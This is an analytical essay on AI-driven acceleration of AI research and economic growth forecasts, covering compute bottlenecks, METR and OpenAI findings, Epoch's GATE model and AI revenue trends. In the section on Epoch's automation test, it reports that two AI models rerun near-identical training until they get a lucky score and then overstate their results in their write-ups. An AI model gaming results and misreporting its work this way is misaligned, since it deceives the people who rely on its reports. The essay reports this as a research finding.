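### Why more researchers may not produce much more research

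If AI could do AI research, it might start a feedback loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such a loop could make AI progress extremely fast. Erdil and Barnett consider such rapid progress about as likely as not if research needs only researchers. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

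Imagine a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a week. With ten times as many researchers, it could choose better experiments and find more bugs beforehand, but it would still run only 100. The elasticity of substitution determines how far the extra research effort can make up for the lack of additional experiments. Nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. The results below assume that research effort and experiments start with equal weight and that the number of experiments stays fixed.

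| Research effort | Research output, elasticity 0.7 | Research output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.7, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers makes research only about five times as productive, though this limit disappears at an elasticity of 1. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak and that AI research could be an exception. They also point out that better software tools and laboratory equipment had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. That point was reasonable in March 2025 but is much less convincing now.

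### AI research in late 2026

METR studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies.

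METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against Erdil and Barnett. But outsiders can't check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

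A doubling is compatible with the bottleneck. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because they are only one source of progress. Assuming an elasticity of 1, she calculates that researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easier discoveries come first. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a fixed number of experiments, the same improvement would take about 5 to 26 times as much research effort. A twofold or threefold speedup is still possible in that case, since both are below the fivefold limit on output.

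The number of experiments may also have grown. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If so, Anthropic sped up partly by easing the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett describe.

OpenAI's figures show that its agents succeeded far more often in October than in March, but the company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better models may not account for all of the increase. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, EconoTimes reports. Writing such code is abstract work with plenty of training data, so neither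 Moravec's paradox nor a shortage of examples easily explains the low rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found that very little of it was high-level planning. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit.

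In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch's Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could manage a whole project. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. They then compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

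The difficulty wasn't only in having the idea, since newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match it fully. This is a single project, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement, but a second study found similar weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), on the website that publishes Narayanan's essays, describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished conference paper. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, R&D World reported.

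### Early tasks and late jobs

In his first essay, Erdil puts research reasoning among the first things AI will automate, but in their joint essay, he and Barnett put research among the last. These claims are compatible because the first is about tasks and the second is about whole jobs. An agent can write a scientist's code years before it can choose the question, run the study and notice when a good result is only luck. The evidence from OpenAI and Epoch fits this, as does Ho's experience with his own job.

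Erdil and Barnett's view also favours the missing-capabilities explanation for why test scores run ahead of economic effects. Benchmarks mostly contain the reasoning tasks that AI learns early, while employers pay mostly for jobs that also require other abilities. If Erdil and Barnett are right, another jump in mathematics scores will be little help in predicting when output per hour will rise. Progress at using a computer, working with colleagues and finishing long projects would be a better guide.

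Erdil and Barnett's prediction about the order of events has held up less well. They expected AI's effects to spread through ordinary jobs before it sped up research dramatically. By late 2026, the largest reported speed-up is inside an AI company, while the effect on national productivity is still hard to find. Computers can often check the work at AI companies, which suits today's models. These companies also have staff who know the tools and can connect them to everything they need. Most law firms don't, so slow adoption probably explains part of the difference.

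## Forecasts from the GATE model and from AI revenue

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructed the estimate as follows. Language models could take on about 20% of US tasks, measured by the wages paid for them. Only 23% of those, a share taken from a study of computer vision, would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts labour costs on these by 30%, and labour is half the total cost, so each becomes 15% cheaper. The same money then buys 17.6% more, and 17.6% of 4.6% is about 0.8%.

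Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that only gets better at what language models already do, but he objects that it holds AI's abilities fixed for a decade. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so anyone extrapolating from it would have missed most of what people now use AI for.

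If abilities did stay fixed, faster adoption would add little. Even if firms automated all of the exposed 20%, the same arithmetic gives a gain of only 3.5%. But the inputs are disputed. The economists Aghion and Bunel changed some of them and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

### How GATE works

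In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the world economy in which AI becomes more capable as people invest in it. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop that begins with investment. Each year the economy spends part of its output on AI chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This spending increases *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Better algorithms increase effective compute immediately because they also run on existing chips, whereas better chip designs have an effect only once new chips are bought.

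Some of the effective compute goes into training, and the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. The share starts at 10% and reaches 100% when a training run uses about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations. The largest run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵. With the default values, nothing new becomes automatable until a training run passes about 4 × 10³⁰ operations, and after that each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. Letting a trained model work longer on a task, with up to 100,000 times as much computing power, can partly replace training and is equivalent to up to about 300 times as much of it.

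The rest of the effective compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to do one person's work. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations a year per worker and the hardest need 10²⁴. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so one digital worker on the hardest tasks would need about 33 H100s with 2025 algorithms.

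People and digital workers then produce output together with equipment and buildings. With the default values, the formula is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where Y is output, K is the stock of equipment and buildings, and A is general productivity, which stays constant. T combines the work done on all tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them of about 0.6. Part of Y pays for the next round of investment, and the loop starts again. An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time.

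| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Training needed to automate everything | 3 × 10³⁶ operations | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Share of capital in output (the exponent on K) | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Time needed to expand chip production cheaply | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |

The estimate of how much training full automation would need is a guess based on Cotra's earlier comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The estimated range spans a factor of 100 million.

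### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

Because the elasticity is below 1, the tasks AI can't do limit output, and how much they limit it depends on what displaced workers do. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier illustration (GATE uses a different value), unlimited AI work on half of all tasks doubles output if the people who used to do those tasks stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those has twice as many workers and output quadruples, ignoring equipment and buildings. In GATE, displaced workers move freely unless the user chooses otherwise.

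Growth in GATE is still very fast. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho report that with the default values the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a historical average of about 3% a year. Growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI does between half and 70%. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be correct. When the team launched the model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), they also advised readers to treat the results as a description of how AI and growth might interact, not as precise predictions.

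The formula for output helps explain such numbers. If the stock of equipment and buildings stays the same, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% increases output by at most about 50%, because of the bottleneck. Whether that growth counts as explosive depends on how fast automation happens. Spread over two years, it is more than 20% a year, but spread over 20 years it is only 2% a year.

GATE does include some causes of delay. The faster the economy adds chips, the more each one costs. With the default values, buying as much computing power in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, while doubling ordinary equipment and buildings within a year costs one and a half times the normal price. The assumption about chips may be too strict, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

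Users can switch on three more obstacles. AI developers may capture only part of the benefit of their research, displaced workers may be unable to change tasks, and investors may not know whether AI will ever automate everything. In the last case, the planner holds back some investment and learns the answer as training runs grow. With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still exceeds 30% around full automation.

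GATE doesn't include delays in adoption by firms. Digital workers can start on a task as soon as AI can do it and there are enough chips to run them, without a manager redesigning a procedure or a regulator approving anything. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that sceptics have criticised the model for leaving out slow adoption, as well as the robots that manual work would require. The paper suggests that a later version could add rules protecting jobs such as judge and lawyer. For now, slow growth in GATE can only result from a lack of AI abilities or chips, so the model can't be used to test whether firms are slow to use what already works. The omission matters because a lag could reduce the 20% growth in the example above to 2%.

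GATE also leaves out some things that would speed up growth. It holds general productivity constant, so AI never helps to invent a better drug or a cheaper battery. Some AI researchers told Potlogea and Ho that the model's assumptions about how quickly AI could improve itself are far too conservative.

### Why real investment is so much lower

The planner in GATE invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, because the world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year and automating their work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. Actual spending is much lower, with AI capital spending approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

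Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the difference. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changes GATE's investment figure for 2025. Adding uncertainty about how much AI can automate reduces it from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. They also suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may be following habit and one another. GATE may also be wrong in some way that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

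Low investment could equally be evidence against GATE. Slow adoption isn't on their list, but it would give investors a good reason to wait. Chips in GATE lose about 30% of their value each year, so if customers need ten years to reorganise around AI, a chip bought today will be worth very little by the time they are ready. Low investment is therefore as consistent with slow adoption as with doubts about what AI will be able to do.

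### A slower forecast from the same bottleneck

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which they call the problem of "weak links". But they based their forecast on US automation since 1950. If AI continues that pattern, they find that growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme case, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

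In their account, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at a task at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers can do almost instantly, though people remain a weak link because they still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth won't speed up until AI has taken over the vast majority of such links.

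GATE has the same kind of bottleneck, so most of the difference comes from how quickly automation proceeds. In GATE, it proceeds as fast as the planner can build and train AI. Jones and Tonetti start from what firms actually automated, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". That history reflects both past delays in adoption and the limits of the machines. Their main forecast therefore assumes, in effect, that firms will be about as slow with AI as they were with earlier technology, while GATE assumes no such delay. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

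### Erdil's forecast from Nvidia's revenue

A month after GATE came out, Erdil (2025) used a simpler method in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He estimated what the world pays for remote work and asked when AI revenue would reach that amount. In the US, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

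He used Nvidia's revenue to measure AI's progress towards that total, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and publishes its results every quarter. The answer depends almost entirely on how he extended the trend.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue | Time until AI could do all remote work |
|---|---|
| It keeps growing at the same percentage rate | 7 to 8 years |
| Its growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | about 20 years |
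| It keeps rising by about $80 billion a year | centuries |

Erdil's median forecast for full automation of remote work was 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He cited as a precedent the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000 but has doubled at most twice more since, after inflation.

He also argued that dramatically better models had not made chips more productive. In early 2025, the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100 chip), which is close to world output per person. Erdil found that this figure had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, so companies could earn more only by installing more chips. He expected this to continue until AI had automated much of the economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if revenue per chip fell.

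### AI revenue in 2026

Revenue has since grown much faster than even Erdil's fastest trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Hardly any technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue has ever doubled it within a year. For the whole generative AI industry, You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion in June.

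If the industry earned $200 billion a year now and tripled that every year, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in a little over four years. With his slowdown of 30% per doubling, it would take roughly 15. The timing therefore still depends more on the slowdown he chooses than on the good results of the past 18 months. You and Bye made a similar projection, in which AI revenue matches the size of today's world economy in about six years, and called it "not really a reasonable forecast". They also warn that growth may already have slowed during 2026. The revenue totals are imprecise because, when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

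Erdil's claim about revenue per chip also looks weaker, because revenue has grown faster than the supply of chips. He put the world's supply in the low millions of H100-equivalents, and Broadcom alone shipped about two million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But from the start of 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose about 16-fold, while growth of 2.5-fold a year would have raised the computing power of new chips less than fivefold. The comparison is rough, because the two companies use only some of the world's chips and their share has been increasing. Still, revenue per chip is probably higher than when Erdil wrote.

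### What revenue can show

Revenue could rise because AI can do more or because more people use what it could already do. The timing in 2026 suggests that AI's greater ability was the cause, at least in programming. You and Bye link this year's acceleration to coding agents, which they think reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in three months. Its customers can't have changed their security rules, contracts and habits that much in so short a time, so many had probably been waiting for a better product.

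The same episode suggests the lag is short when customers already know the tools, as programmers did. You and Bye also think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because people are still adopting the existing ones. They leave open whether each new level of ability will start its own wave of adoption or whether demand for AI will eventually level off.

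Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because prices are falling so fast. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, customers satisfied with last year's model could use 13 times as much of it without spending more. This is a problem for Erdil's threshold, because if competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wages it replaced, AI could do all remote work and earn only $2 trillion. Revenue can also overstate AI's usefulness, since some firms are still paying mainly to experiment, as Furman pointed out.

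A shortage of chips may soon explain less of the gap. In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI used supplies of computer memory to estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. The upper figures exceed the number of workers in the US, and Epoch AI asked in an accompanying essay whether there would be work for so many. Under GATE's formula, a narrow range of tasks would matter more than the number of agents. If AI can do only 10% of tasks, even an unlimited supply of digital workers raises output at most 19% above its level without AI, unless the economy also adds equipment and buildings.
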